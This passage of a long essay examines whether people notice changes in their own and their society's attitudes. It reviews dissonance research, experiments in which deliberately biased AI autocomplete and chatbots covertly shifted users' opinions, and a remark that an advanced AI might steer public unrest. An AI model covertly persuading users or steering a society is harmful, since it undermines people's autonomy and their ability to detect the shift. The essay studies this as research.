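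Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also suggested that the pandemic, overly long essays or the short unrelated task that students did first could have prevented the effect. Sleegers and colleagues replied that if a brief task beforehand can prevent dissonance, dissonance must be rare in daily life, where people are nearly always in the middle of something. Choice may also matter more in some cultures than in others. The replication found no significant variation between laboratories, but *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* sets out a plan to reanalyse the data from 18 countries according to how individualistic people and their societies are.

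### Is the earlier attitude lost?

The replication casts doubt on Rodriguez's finding about memory, which depends on the difference between volunteers and assigned students. It found that volunteering, rather than being assigned, hardly affects attitudes, and if volunteering does not change an attitude, there is no extra change for misremembering to hide.

Errors in the first survey could have produced a misleading result. Rodriguez calculated both the change in attitude and the error in memory by subtracting the same original answer. If a student whose real support for the rise was 4 carelessly ticked 2, both figures would be two points too high, even if the student's attitude never changed and was remembered perfectly. Such errors could also make the two figures correlate across students, and Rodriguez took that correlation as evidence that the change in attitude had produced the false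 memory. Random assignment should spread the errors evenly between the groups. A gap as large as the one Rodriguez found would rarely occur by chance in a single study, but some will occur in a field with many small studies.

The case that people misremember their views after acting against them therefore rests mainly on experiments in which other people persuaded the participants. When students read one-sided arguments about spanking, or pupils heard a confident speaker argue about busing, their memories of their earlier views shifted with their attitudes. There is no obvious reason why memory should work differently when people come up with the arguments themselves. Vaidis and colleagues could have tested this, because they had the original answers of more than 2,700 students on file, but they did not ask the students to recall those answers.

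The old attitude is probably not erased, even when people misremember it. Paying Germans for accurate answers slightly improved their memories of their earlier views on the pandemic, so some trace of those views must have remained. Attitudes also moved only about half a point on a nine-point scale after a single essay, and people easily miss changes that small without any motive to forget them. An employee who has to defend a company's policies every week might change their attitude much more. The replication measured attitudes once, right after one short essay, so it can't show whether such shifts last or add up.

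## Do people notice when AI systems shift their opinions?

People who write with an AI assistant may end up arguing for a view without being asked to, because the software offered the words, whereas students in dissonance experiments know that someone asked them to argue for higher fees. Many email programs and word processors now have autocomplete, which suggests how a sentence might continue and lets the user accept by pressing a key.

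### Autocomplete with an opinion

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 2,582 people to test whether one-sided suggestions change what people think (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*). Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

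In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing. One group wrote without help. A second group wrote with autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from an AI model that the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before they began. Everyone then gave their opinion of testing in a survey that also covered unrelated topics, to hide the purpose of the study.

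On a five-point scale, people who used the biased autocomplete were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote without help. The list of arguments had a weaker effect.

In the second experiment, researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The AI's suggestions leaned left or right depending on the topic. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who typed "In my view" and received a completion saying the death penalty should be illegal because it is cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of people who wrote with the AI moved towards its position, while those of people who wrote without help did not.

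It is unclear why autocomplete shifted attitudes more than the list did. In a preprint, the researchers said the comparison showed that part of the influence came from people building biased viewpoints into their own writing. The published abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, says only that the biased information coming more easily to mind does not fully explain the effect. The weaker claim is safer because autocomplete differs from a list in several ways, such as responding to what the writer has just typed and appearing throughout the task.

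Accepting the suggestions also does not seem necessary for opinions to shift. About 30% of participants in the first experiment accepted none, and their opinions shifted too. These participants were not a random subset, since people who disagree with an assistant tend to accept less from it, but that should have made their shift look smaller.

### What participants failed to notice

About three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Most also disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* concludes that participants tended not to notice that their thinking had changed. The answers do not quite establish this, because a participant who denies any influence may know that her opinion has changed and believe that she reasoned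 her way there. She may also be right that she wasn't influenced, since an average shift of half a point could come from a quarter of the group moving by two points.

In an earlier experiment by the same research group, 1,506 Americans wrote a post on whether social media is good for society (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*). One group received autocomplete suggestions arguing that it is good, another received suggestions arguing that it is bad, and a control group wrote without help. In the survey afterwards, 45% of those who received the favourable suggestions said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

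Participants also said whether the suggestions were balanced and whether the assistant had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument.

| Whose view the assistant supported | Noticed that suggestions were not balanced | Said the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own | 10% | 34% |
| The opposite of the participant's | 30% | about 20% |

The first column of percentages is good evidence that people overlooked the bias, because independent raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested took the intended side. The second column is weaker evidence that they overlooked its influence. The favourable assistant raised the share who approved of social media by ten percentage points, which could happen if only a tenth of that group changed their answer, and more people than that reported some influence. The second experiment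 by Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded the opinions needed to check, as with the Pennsylvania voters, whether the people who reported an influence were the ones whose opinions had shifted.

Jakesch and colleagues also came close to testing consistency bias, though that was not their aim. They did not ask for opinions before the writing task, because stating an opinion might have committed people to it. At the end, they asked participants whether they had believed before the task that social media was good for society. Although participants were randomly assigned to an assistant, the assistants shifted what they said they had believed earlier by 14% of a standard deviation.

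Current opinions had moved about 20% of a standard deviation from the control group in each direction. If the 14% is also measured against the control group, the displacement is about two thirds, similar to the experiments on spanking. If it is the difference between the two AI groups, the displacement is about one third. Both estimates assume that the two sets of answers were similarly spread out. Either way, people remembered their past opinions as closer to what the assistant had argued a few minutes earlier.

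### Judging suggestions before finishing a thought

To find out how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated assistant. During each interview, they replayed the writing session on screen and paused it to ask what the person had been thinking. They describe a process with three stages:

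1. A suggestion appears when the writer pauses to think, and the writer stops to read it.
2. The writer keeps it if it seems true enough, or at least does not contradict what they meant to say.
3. The writer rewords it or adds an example from their own life.

One participant, a trained writer, described the first stage: "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted one criticism after another because none of them was wrong. Two people came to trust the assistant so much that they began accepting suggestions before they had finished reading them.

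Most participants nevertheless felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion. One said they could not have been influenced because they had turned some suggestions down. Participants were partly right, since they decided which sentences to keep, but they did not choose which ideas the assistant offered. Someone who reads five criticisms of social media and agrees with each can end up with a lower opinion of it, even if all five are true.

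Some participants noticed the change. One said the finished text had "deviated from my original neutral stance, but I was fine with it", because it was always possible to take the words back. Three others found the assistant intrusive, and one of them noticed that it was always positive about social media and argued against it.

Such accounts may include confabulation, though the replay helps by tying each one to what was on the screen at that moment. Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, 462 of them written without AI. This analysis shows in more detail how the earlier effect arose, but it does not test again whether the effect exists.

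In these sessions, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, presumably because reading and judging suggestions took time. They also wrote about what the assistant brought up. In the group whose assistant criticised social media, 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the finished text were about addiction and distraction. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had four times the odds of covering it, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words.

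Part of this link may come from the writer's topic influencing the suggestions, because autocomplete continues what the writer has begun. Someone who starts a sentence about loneliness will see suggestions about loneliness. But people were randomly assigned an assistant, and those with the favourable one wrote more about staying connected, while those with the critical one wrote more about bullying and addiction. The assistants therefore also affected which topics people chose.

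### Remembering whose idea it was

A writer who has reworded a chatbot's suggestion and added a personal example may later believe the idea was their own. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested this with 184 people in Britain and the United States. Participants came up with 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, half of them with a chatbot. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, again with the chatbot half the time. About a week later, they read the sentences again, mixed with others they had never seen, and said where each idea and each sentence had come from.

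| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Recalled the source of the idea correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% |

The 37.7% accuracy is below the 50% expected from guessing. When people had put the chatbot's idea into their own words, they usually remembered the idea as theirs. They also overestimated how well they had done, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

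The test showed participants only the finished sentences, not the few keywords that made up each original idea. They may have recognised the style as their own or the chatbot's and assumed the idea came from the same source. This would explain why mixed cases were the hardest. It doesn't make the result less relevant, because people who reread an old email or essay also have only the finished text to go on.

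Zindulka and colleagues chose problems on which people have few strong opinions, so the experiment does not show that anyone's attitude changed. But in reactive writing, the AI often supplies an idea and the person supplies the words, which is the combination that people remembered worst. Someone who mistakes such an idea for their own has no reason to ask whether the assistant was biased.

### Why warnings help with chatbots but not with autocomplete

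In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether people's opinions would shift less if they were told the assistant was biased. They told some participants before the writing task and others straight afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift.

Warnings have made chatbots that argue openly less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of the belief. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others read a similar message that also described the political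 donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, and included a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

| Message before the conversation | Change in agreement with the belief (scale of 0 to 4) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.20 | |
| Training data favours the other party | −0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with details about Altman | −0.86 | 28% |

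The warnings made the chatbot less persuasive, but people who read the stronger one still changed their opinions roughly three quarters as much as people who read no warning. They also wrote more and argued back more. The chatbot was defending the consensus among economists, so the warnings made people more resistant to information that was probably accurate.

Warnings don't need partisan hostility to work, though it might explain why these did. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave people a general warning that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). Also telling people which side the AI would argue for made no significant difference.

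The protection from warnings may have been stronger than measured. The AI nearly always argued against people's first answers, so it pushed extreme answers towards the middle, where many would have drifted anyway. No warning could have prevented that drift.

DiGiuseppe and Robison gave another group a general warning that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and it had significantly less effect than either partisan message. Perhaps people resist when they suspect that someone is trying to persuade them, but not when they hear that a tool built with good intentions has flaws. The warnings about autocomplete may have sounded more like a notice about flaws. Science News compares one of them to the usual notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

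Another explanation is the task. In a conversation, the chatbot makes a claim and the user replies, so a warned user has something to argue against. Autocomplete instead puts the claim in the second half of the user's own sentence. A warned writer may check each suggestion more carefully and still find nothing wrong with it, because the bias lies in which points the tool suggests. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, likewise argues that spotting a bad suggestion is a different skill from noticing that one's view of the whole problem has shifted.

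*Warning people about the risk of AI error* fits this explanation. In three experiments, people decided whether tissue samples showed a disease, and most of them had recommendations from an AI system. Warnings that the AI could be wrong reduced the bias they picked up from it. They could check each recommendation against the proportion of dark and light cells in the sample, whereas someone writing about the death penalty has no similar way to check whether the arguments offered are a fair selection.

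Writing may also change opinions in a way that knowing about the bias doesn't undo. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the study's lead author, told Dolan that the cause could be cognitive dissonance, self-perception or having the biased arguments more readily in mind. In the large replication of the dissonance experiments, students who had to argue for higher fees knew why they had written the essay, but writing it still changed their attitudes. And because a debriefing tells people that the assistant was biased but not that their own opinions have shifted, anyone who feels unaffected will see no reason to reconsider.

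But the warnings about autocomplete may have had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to detect. If its 1,097 participants were divided equally among four groups (no AI, AI without a warning, AI with a warning and AI with a debriefing) and ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.2 points. If the shift was again half a point, a warning as effective as the stronger partisan one would have reduced it by only 0.14 points. The researchers could easily have missed that, though they would have had a better chance of detecting a reduction by half. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would have made the comparison more precise.

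A direct test would randomly assign people to a chatbot or to autocomplete and give both groups the same warning on the same topic. Until someone runs it, the difference between the two could come from the wording, the topics or the way people use the tools.

### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

All these experiments on opinions used short tasks on topics the researchers chose. In ordinary life, people talk with chatbots for months, and rarely about politics. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and had American voters use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks.

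For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and at the end, one of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each person's view.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
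|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Rise in ratings of the chatbot as trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

One reason for the small effect is that basic income seldom came up. The hidden arguments appeared in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw one, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to prompt more of them. But people who did see them moved only slightly more, by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. The chatbot usually mentioned basic income in passing, in about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open condition.

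Participants in the hidden group did notice something, rating the chatbot as slightly more biased and being less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues conclude that changing a chatbot's instructions may not be enough to persuade people effectively without being detected. In their study, the most effective persuasion was also by far the easiest to recognise.

The autocomplete experiments seem to contradict this, because suggestions that most people thought balanced moved opinions by half a point. But participants had to write an essay on the disputed topic. Few people normally write about topics like fracking, so autocomplete might also have little effect over eight weeks of ordinary use. An assistant that helps with every email, though, has far more chances to shape how its user phrases things than a chatbot that discusses the economy only when someone brings it up.

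The field experiment also differs from gradual drift in ways that could hide a larger effect. The chatbot pushed supporters of basic income one way and opponents the other, so its influence would largely cancel out across a population. A chatbot with a consistent slant would push everyone in the same direction on many issues at once. Participants also knew they were in a study and answered a question about basic income almost every week, which may have helped them keep their answers consistent.

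Still, the groups did not differ significantly in any of the seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks, so there is no sign that small effects were building up. The chatbot's influence could last for a while when people did discuss a subject with it. In a separate test earlier in the study, the researchers had paid participants to talk with the chatbot about social media. Those whose chatbot presented social media favourably became 0.17 standard deviations more favourable, and 0.10 of that shift remained three weeks later.

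Velez and colleagues measured whether people noticed the chatbot's bias, but not whether they noticed any change in their own opinions. The researchers had people's earlier answers, so they could have tested how accurately people remembered them.

The issues in these studies are also narrower than values, though the experiment in Hong Kong, in which a chatbot shifted moral ratings, comes closer. In all of these experiments on opinions, the researchers chose which side the AI would take, so none tested the unplanned biases of an ordinary assistant. Requarth would most like to see a study that follows scientists who use AI in their own field and checks whether their thinking shifts without their noticing. He wrote that nobody had run one as of May 2026.

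## Can a society tell how its own attitudes have changed?

A woman who has forgotten what she thought of same-sex marriage in 1995 may still know what most Americans thought of it. No state allowed it then, television comedies of the time made jokes she would now find cruel, and her uncle still holds the view that used to be common. This evidence doesn't change when her views do, whereas her memory of her own attitude tends to shift towards what she thinks now. A population could therefore know that its attitudes had changed even if every member misremembered their own past views.

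Researchers disagree about how well people know this, even when they analyse the same answers.

### Guessing the results of old polls

For *Widespread misperceptions of long-term attitude change* (2022), Mastroianni and Dana asked 150 people to name topics on which American opinion had changed over the past 50 years. They then found 51 questions on such topics that pollsters had asked representative samples at least ten years apart. According to *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, Mastroianni's informal account of the research on Experimental History, each of 943 Americans saw 20 of the questions and estimated how people had answered in the earliest and latest years on record. For example, participants guessed what share of people agreed in 1986 and in 2018 that a child sometimes needs a good, hard spanking.

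For each question, Mastroianni and Dana compared the average guessed change with the change in the polls. People overestimated the change on 57% of the questions and underestimated it on 20%. They got the direction wrong on another 20%, which includes seeing a change that had not happened or missing one that had. The average guess was right on two questions, or 4%.

Each question drew about 370 guesses, so an average that missed by only a few percentage points could count as wrong, but many of the errors were large. More than half the time, people were wrong about whether a minority view had become a majority view or the reverse. They thought support for banning handguns had risen since 1987, although it had fallen. In 1990, between 40% and 50% of Americans said they would oppose a close relative marrying someone who was Black, Hispanic or Asian. That share has since dropped below 10%, and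 people underestimated the drop.

Older participants had lived through more of these changes but guessed no better than younger ones, however far back the question went. People who held an opinion and people who rejected it also made similar errors. Mastroianni and Dana concluded that both groups relied on the same stereotype, that people used to be very conservative and are now much more liberal. In a second study, participants identified the more liberal answer to each question. They overestimated the shift towards that answer, and overestimated it more on questions they thought revealed more about a person's politics.

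### The same guesses, judged by another standard

In *The accuracy of gist*, Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025) argue that people grasp the direction and relative size of attitude changes even when they get the percentages wrong. They reanalysed Mastroianni and Dana's data together with two other sets of guesses, from 2,236 Americans in all. One of the added sets contained estimated percentages for 98 issues. In the second, people said whether support on 74 issues had gone up or down over 40 years, and whether by more or less than 15 percentage points.

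Across issues, the correlation between the average perceived change and the actual change was 0.71 in two of the datasets and 0.72 in the third. Among people who thought an attitude had changed, an average of 70% picked the right direction.

An invented example shows how both teams can be right about the same data. Suppose that pollsters have tracked five attitudes, and that people guess how far each has moved, in percentage points:

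| Attitude | Real change | Average guess | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | +8 | Wrong direction |
| B | +2 | +6 | Overestimate |
| C | +6 | +24 | Overestimate |
| D | +10 | +16 | Overestimate |
| E | +36 | +24 | Underestimate |

Every guess is wrong, and the errors occur in about the proportions that Mastroianni and Dana found. Yet the correlation between the two columns is 0.71, because people mostly guessed higher for the attitudes that rose more.

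A correlation does not change with an error that applies equally to every attitude. The correlation here would still be 0.71 if people had added ten points to all five guesses, or if all five attitudes had moved another ten points in the same direction and nobody had noticed. This matters for value drift because an AI system with a consistent slant could push many attitudes the same way at once, and people could miss that whole shift without lowering the correlation.

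The 70% figure should also be compared with the 50% that random guessing would get right, and it leaves out everyone who thought an attitude had not changed. If most attitudes became more liberal, a person who always guessed "more liberal" would be right more than half the time without knowing anything about particular issues.

Vartanova and colleagues reply that a blanket assumption of this kind could not help people tell fast changes from slow ones. Between 92% and 99% of participants, depending on the dataset, tended to give higher guesses for attitudes that had risen more. But a participant only had to do somewhat better than chance to be counted in that figure. Mastroianni and Dana also describe a stereotype that people applied more strongly to some questions than to others, so it is not a blanket assumption. If the attitudes that seem most political also changed most, the stereotype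 alone could produce much of the correlation.

The average guesses in the three datasets correlated with one another at 0.92 to 0.94, far more closely than they matched the polls. Individual errors largely cancel out in an average, so the errors that remain must mostly be ones that many people share. Americans seem to share beliefs about how opinion has changed, and those beliefs are right about most of the large changes but wrong about some others.

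### Where the shared picture goes wrong

When an attitude had changed a lot, people nearly always knew the direction, but they tended to underestimate the fastest changes. For example, they knew that support for same-sex marriage had risen, but not by how much. A society is therefore unlikely to miss a dramatic change in its attitudes, and more likely to misjudge the size of that change or to miss a slow one.

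People were most clearly wrong about which way attitudes had moved on gun laws and climate change. Vartanova and colleagues suggest that when people have little information, they infer how opinion would have responded to events. After many mass shootings, for example, they might expect support for gun control to have grown. Experimental History gives a similar explanation for immigration. Americans had become friendlier to immigrants, but participants thought they had become more hostile, presumably because Donald Trump had won an election while promising a border wall.

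Laws can mislead people in the same way. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck surveyed Americans shortly before and again after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015. Participants' own support had not changed, but they now thought other people were more supportive. The woman who infers past opinion from past law is using a reasonable clue, but a few judges can change the law while public opinion stays the same.

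People also misjudge what others think now. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber found in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (2022) that 66% to 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, while the average American thought only a minority did. Vartanova and colleagues suspect that people estimate past opinion by adjusting from present opinion. If so, an error about the present carries over into the estimate of the past. The estimated change may still be about right, since both estimates are off by a similar amount, but people will be wrong about whether a view was ever in the majority.

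### Seeing a decline that did not happen

People can also perceive a change where there has been little or none. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions about whether people had become less honest, kind or respectful. Pollsters had asked more than 220,000 Americans these questions between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, a majority said that morality had declined, and the share who said so stayed about the same throughout the 70 years. The results from 59 other countries were similar.

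To test whether morality had actually declined, Mastroianni and Gilbert examined 107 questions about the present that pollsters had repeated over at least ten years. Pollsters had asked, for example, whether others had treated the respondent with respect the day before, or whether the respondent had let a stranger go ahead in a queue. The answers hardly changed between 1965 and 2020. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in answers.

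That percentage makes a trend look smaller than it is, because most of the variation is between individuals. If a survey spreads its interviews evenly over a period and the average moves in a straight line, the total shift in standard deviations is:

total shift = √(12 × share of variation explained by the year)

For 0.3%, this gives √0.036, or about 0.19 standard deviations. The surveys are therefore consistent with a slight drift in either direction. But when Mastroianni and Gilbert asked Americans in 2020 to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were that year and 20 years earlier, the ratings for 2020 were 0.71 standard deviations lower. The surveys of current behaviour do not suggest a decline that steep.

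The other defence of the perceived decline is that people's standards fell along with their behaviour, so that they gave the same answers about a worse world (a response shift). Mastroianni and Gilbert use the example of traffic, which Los Angeles residents might have called "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022. They reply that most of their questions were about specific acts, such as "letting a stranger go ahead", whose meaning can hardly have changed. This reply is weaker for questions about feeling respected, since what counts as respect may well have changed.

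Mastroianni and Gilbert's own explanation has two parts. People hear more bad news than good about strangers, so the present looks immoral. Bad memories also fade faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it was. If this is right, the illusion should be weaker for people's own acquaintances, about whom they know many good things, and for the time before they were born, which they can't remember. Both predictions held. Participants thought that the people they had known since 2005 had become better. In another study, they gave these average ratings on a seven-point scale:

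| Period | How moral people were |
|---|---|
| 40 years before the participant's birth | 5.05 |
| 20 years before | 5.14 |
| Year of birth | 5.13 |
| When the participant was 20 | 4.96 |
| 2021 | 4.27 |

People of all ages believed that moral decline had begun around the time they were born. Mastroianni and Gilbert say that other causes could produce the same pattern.

The surveys asked about behaviour such as honesty, not how much people value it, but they show that a general sense of decline reveals little. In every decade, most people said that morality was declining. They would presumably say the same if AI systems were making people less honest, and nobody could tell from their answers that anything new had happened. More specific questions seem to work better. In the same body of surveys, 59% of respondents said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, and 51% said the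 same about people with physical disabilities.

### When attitudes change but nobody's mind does

In all of these studies, people judged the population as a whole, whose attitudes can change through cohort replacement even if no individual's do. Suppose that a town has equal numbers of people in three age groups, that everyone dies at 80, and that nobody ever changes their mind about legal marijuana. The table shows how many support it:

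| Age | Support today | Support 20 years later |
|---|---|---|
| 20–39 | 60% | 80% |
| 40–59 | 40% | 60% |
| 60–79 | 20% | 40% |
| Whole town | 40% | 60% |

The oldest group has died, a new generation has grown up, and everyone else has moved down a row. A minority view has become a majority view. The size of the change follows from a simple formula:

change = share of people who left × (newcomers' support − leavers' support)

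In this example, a third of the town left and the gap in support was 60 points, so the town's overall support changed by a third of 60, or 20 points, even though everyone who lived through the change can truthfully say "I have always thought this".

The formula also shows when replacement alone cannot explain a change in attitudes. American support for legal marijuana rose by nearly 25 points in less than ten years. Even if a fifth of adults had left the population in that time, all of them opponents, and supporters had replaced them all, support would have risen by only 20 points, so some people must have changed their minds.

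Abortion is a clearer case of individual change. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* found only small differences between American generations but larger ones between survey years, so generational replacement can explain little of the change. Attitudes became more conservative in the 1980s, more liberal in the 1990s, and sharply more conservative around the turn of the century. They have since drifted in a liberal direction, and support for legal abortion was highest in 2022, the last year of the data. A stereotype of steady liberalisation would miss these reversals, and participants in Mastroianni and Dana's study overestimated the long-term rise in support for abortion.

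In the imaginary town, a young woman could learn about the change by comparing her views with her grandfather's. But their views might also differ because people become less tolerant of marijuana as they age, in which case her generation will one day agree with him. To know which explanation is right, she would need to know what he thought at her age, and by now he may remember that badly. After he dies, she would need a record even to compare their current views.

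### Each generation's idea of normal

In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how a decline can go unnoticed over several generations. Scientists tended to treat the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measure later losses from there. The next generation started work when stocks were smaller and treated that level as normal. Researchers call this shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation may judge the losses of its own time correctly and still miss the total decline.

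The evidence for shifting baseline syndrome comes mainly from fishing and farming. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries that compared how people of different ages, or with different amounts of experience, perceived the state of nature. Of the 64 results that showed a clear direction, 55 found that older people had higher baselines, meaning they remembered a richer environment or perceived more damage. In one Italian study, the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest.

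These figures don't establish that baselines shifted. Some of the studies asked how much the environment had changed, and someone who has fished for 50 years has had more time to see change than someone who has fished for five. Older people might also remember the past as better than it was, as they seem to do with morality. Soga and Gaston think this probably doesn't matter much, since the environment really had deteriorated in nearly all the places studied. They are more concerned that every study surveyed people only once, and that fisheries researchers who found no age difference may not have published their results.

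*Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?* (Jones, Turvey and Papworth, 2021) found no such pattern among people who manage nature reserves in Britain. The researchers asked managers how abundant certain bird species were, had been at their peak and ought to be. More experienced managers did not give significantly different answers from newer ones, and the researchers calculated that any difference too small for them to detect would also be too small to matter in practice. Managers may do better than fishers because they can consult bird counts made before they started work, though the study did not test this.

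Shifting baselines probably distort people's sense of past attitudes more than their sense of past fish stocks, because a fisher handles the catch every day but nobody sees what a whole population thinks. This may be why older people perceived more environmental damage than younger people did but were no better at guessing how opinion had changed. People born after a value has weakened have never known a society in which it was strong, and may have no particular reason to look for one.

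### Would people notice and fight back?

Kulveit and colleagues describe people gradually losing influence over their culture, economy and state. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat society as passive, because they include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow things down. People interpret, rightly or wrongly, what a new technology is doing to them. Some of these interpretations give a group a shared grievance and a goal, and the group then organises and changes how others use the technology.

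Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval even before anyone has built it, and Jedlička calls this upheaval a "social singularity". Jedlička expects countries with different laws and institutions to take different paths. If they do, people in one country could notice how their own attitudes have changed by looking at another.

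The objection is strongest where the harm is economic. The Luddites did not have to remember their old values to know that machines threatened their livelihoods. Jedlička's best example of a cultural change is the printing press, which helped spread the ideas of the Reformation. Europeans noticed that religious beliefs were changing, and fought over them for more than a century. But the change was hard to miss, because large numbers of people kept their old beliefs, and Catholics and Protestants lived close enough to see what the other side believed.

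The best reply to Jedlička is that a society needs disagreement and information to reflect on itself, and AI may affect both. If AI systems shifted nearly everyone's attitudes in the same direction at a similar pace, the woman's uncle would change along with her, and talking to him would no longer remind her what people used to think. Foreign countries would also be less useful for comparison if their citizens used the same few systems.

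Vartanova and colleagues do not know how people form their fairly accurate picture of changing attitudes, but they mention media coverage, personal conversations and visible changes in policy as possible sources. AI systems can now write or select much of the media coverage and take part in the conversations. Participants made all of the guesses between December 2016 and November 2022, before chatbots came into wide use, so their accuracy may not carry over to the present. Accuracy could also improve, since a chatbot that looked up old polls would easily beat the guesses in Mastroianni and Dana's study. Whether accuracy improves or declines depends on how companies build the systems and what people ask them, and none of these studies tested it.

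A society that reflects on itself may respond to a change that never happened. In a later experiment, Mastroianni and Dana asked people to imagine that support for limiting immigration had either risen from 42% to 56%, roughly what participants in the first study believed, or fallen from 42% to 35%, close to the truth. People thought it far more justifiable for Congress to limit immigration in the first case, whatever their own view. Survey archives could correct such mistakes, but when the researchers showed people the real figures in pilot studies, many did not believe them.

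People can also resist a change without knowing what caused it. Jedlička remarks that when companies lay off workers, whom the public blames matters more than whether AI was the reason. This supports the prediction of conflict but weakens the idea that conflict will correct the drift, because people who blame the wrong cause may win their fight and leave the real cause in place.

Jedlička accepts part of this reply. Past societies recovered from disruptive technologies, but that does not guarantee that the next society will, and a sufficiently advanced AI might foresee unrest and steer it. Jedlička also allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a revolt breaks out. Jedlička describes a study in which children became attached to simple robots within days, and expects AI in care and upbringing to alter social norms over the long run. If a revolt came only after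 a generation had grown up with such AI, many of the people who remembered the earlier norms would have died (cohort replacement), and the rebels would judge their losses against a later baseline.

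## Would people who saw the change count it as a loss?

Even someone who sees clearly that their values have changed can judge the change only by the values they hold now. Suppose a woman of 30 judges how well she lives by weighting honesty at 70% and kindness at 30%. By 50 she has gradually reversed these weights without choosing to, and the way she lives has changed to match. At 30 she scored 8 out of 10 for honesty and 4 for kindness, and at 50 she scores 4 and 8.

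| | Her life at 30 | Her life at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by her values at 30 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Judged by her values at 50 | 5.2 | 6.8 |

At 50 she calls her shift from honesty toward kindness a gain, though at 30 she would have called it a loss. If she had shifted from kindness toward honesty instead, she would have called that a gain too. Her approval is weak evidence that the change was good, because people who live by their values will afterward approve of almost any change in those values. A perfect record of her answers at both ages would show how far she moved, but not which weighting of honesty and kindness was better.

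### Why people look down on their past selves

People also tend to think of their past selves as inferior. In *From chump to champ*, Wilson and Ross (2001) found across six studies that participants were more critical of their distant past selves than of their current ones. In one of the studies, participants believed they had improved even when ratings given at the time showed no improvement. Participants also thought they had improved more than their acquaintances and siblings had over the same period.

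Wilson and Ross think people criticise who they were long ago because it helps them feel good about who they are now and does them no harm. As this explanation predicts, the pattern was stronger for qualities that people considered important, which for many would presumably include their moral values.

Baldwin, Alves and Unkelbach (2024), in *A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals*, explain the pattern without assuming that people want to flatter themselves. Good qualities are more common and more alike than bad ones. So when people compare their past and present selves, the qualities the two share are likely to be good, and those that set the past self apart are likely to be faults. Six experiments with 1,796 people supported this account and gave no evidence of a self-flattering motive. If the account is right, even people without that motive will tend to see what has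 changed as a fault they left behind.

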